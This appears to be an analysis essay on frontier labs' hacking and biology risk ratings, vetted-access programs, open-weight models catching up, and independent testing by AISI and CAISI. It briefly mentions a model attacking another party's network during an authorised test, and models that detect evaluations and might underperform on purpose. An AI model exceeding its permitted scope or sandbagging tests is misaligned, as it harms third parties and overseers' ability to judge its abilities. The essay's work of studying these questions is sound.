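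Access restrictions are also a poor defense against this kind of accident. Checking customers' identities helps against dishonest customers, but not when an honest security team asks a model to test the team's own network and the model attacks someone else's. The vetted team might even face a higher risk than the public, because its version has fewer blocks. Limiting the number of users reduces the opportunities for such accidents, but monitoring and properly isolated test environments address the cause more directly.

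The incidents can't have caused the restrictions that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in the spring. They might have influenced Google's program in September and the safeguards on Astra, since both companies were preparing releases after at least one break-in had become public. No lab has cited the incidents as its reason for vetting customers.

### Developers that do not vet their users

Meta released Muse Spark as we would expect if restrictions followed measured danger. The model scored 43.5% on CyberGym, compared with about 67% for Opus 4.6. It solved none of the 10 scenarios in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks, while GPT-5.4 had solved five of 11 in an earlier version. Meta rated the hacking risk "moderate or lower" and made the model available to everyone in its Meta AI assistant. It had little reason to vet users when competitors already sold models that were better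 at hacking.

Biology is a more revealing case because Meta couldn't rule out danger there. It rated Muse Spark's chemical and biological risk as high before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, added monitoring for persistent misuse, and released it to the public. OpenAI also rated GPT-5.5 High for biology and released it with the same kind of safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI have since added vetted access for biologists, so labs that give their models similar ratings can still disagree about whether some customers should get more access.

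xAI had little need to vet anyone if it was right, in December 2025, that its models were still worse at hacking than a human professional. But that was xAI's own judgment, and it can't cover the more capable models the company has released since.

Chinese developers of open-weight models are the clearest exception. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest leading models. Yet it was the strongest open-weight model at hacking so far, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, and its safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive operations.

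Lower ability explains only part of that difference. OpenAI trained GPT-5.4, which was weaker than GPT-5.5, to refuse requests to deploy malware or steal credentials. Moonshot could have trained Kimi K3 to refuse similar requests, although people who download a model can usually remove that training. Moonshot could not have run a trusted access program for weights that anyone can copy. A developer vets its users only if it has a dangerous model, keeps control of it and thinks preventing misuse is its job.

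Open-weight models also limit how long the restrictions can be useful. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder points out that open models are also much cheaper to run.

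If the same gap applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight model with its April abilities would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. The gap may be wider, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large step. In February AISI estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 substantially exceeded that trend, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In July, Kimi K3 was still well behind Mythos Preview.

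One way to tell caution from habit is to see whether a lab relaxes its filters once anyone can download a model as good as Mythos Preview. Filters on a model of that level would then prevent very little harm, so a lab that follows measured danger should keep them only for what its newer models add. If the filters stay for years after they stop protecting anyone, reputation or profit would be a better explanation than caution.

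### Who can check a lab's rating?

OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra is more believable than a boast would be, because the company paused the model and had to build stronger safeguards as a result. But the rating also suited a launch that OpenAI was presenting as historic. Two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era" (Franzen, 2026). OpenAI has long aimed to build AGI, or artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI that outperforms people at most valuable work.

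A low rating deserves at least as much suspicion as a high one, since it lets a company release a model sooner and with weaker safeguards. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 below Critical largely on the basis of VulnLMP, its own internal test. The definition of Critical also leaves a lot to judgment. It requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, so one reader might rate a model that breaks two as High while another rates it Critical.

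Outside testers also evaluated GPT-5.5, and their impressions differed somewhat. CAISI's experts saw only a marginal increase in ability over GPT-5.3-Codex on tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model to finish AISI's 32-step attack. On Irregular's long attack scenarios, it succeeded in 26% of attempts, up from 9% for GPT-5.4. These findings don't contradict each other, because the testers used different tasks, but a reader who saw only one of them could misjudge how much had changed.

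Most of these outside findings reached the public through OpenAI's system card, where the company chose how to summarize them. AISI is more useful to outsiders because it publishes results under its own name and runs the same tests on different companies' models. Without it, people would have to compare GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview using each lab's description of its own model.

That measure is now at risk. On September 22, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Three days later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with AISI until US authorities had tested them. A senior US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company had replied to Kelly's request for confirmation.

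The request may only delay AISI's access, and AISI was still working with OpenAI earlier that month. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes AISI's evaluations of the model's alignment and of how easily people can monitor its reasoning. But a delay matters when a lab decides on access before release, because a later test can't influence the decision, and the public learns about a mistake only once the model is in use.

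CAISI could do the same job, and its joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, shows that it can publish clear comparisons. But it may be less willing to publish an unflattering result about an American lab, because it belongs to a government that negotiates with those labs over their releases and has kept its testing framework secret.

A model that can detect a test could in principle hide its abilities by underperforming, which is a problem for every evaluator. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Meta's Muse Spark showed more awareness of being evaluated than any model it had previously examined. Meta's follow-up found that this awareness affected behavior in three of 20 evaluations, none of which concerned dangerous abilities, but Meta admits that behavioral tests alone can't rule out hidden abilities. Apollo looked for deliberate underperformance in GPT-5.5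 and didn't find it, although the model's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test.

To measure a model's underlying ability, AISI needs a version with fewer refusals, which only the lab can provide. AISI can buy access after release like any customer, but that version is filtered and refuses many of the requests that would reveal how dangerous the model is.
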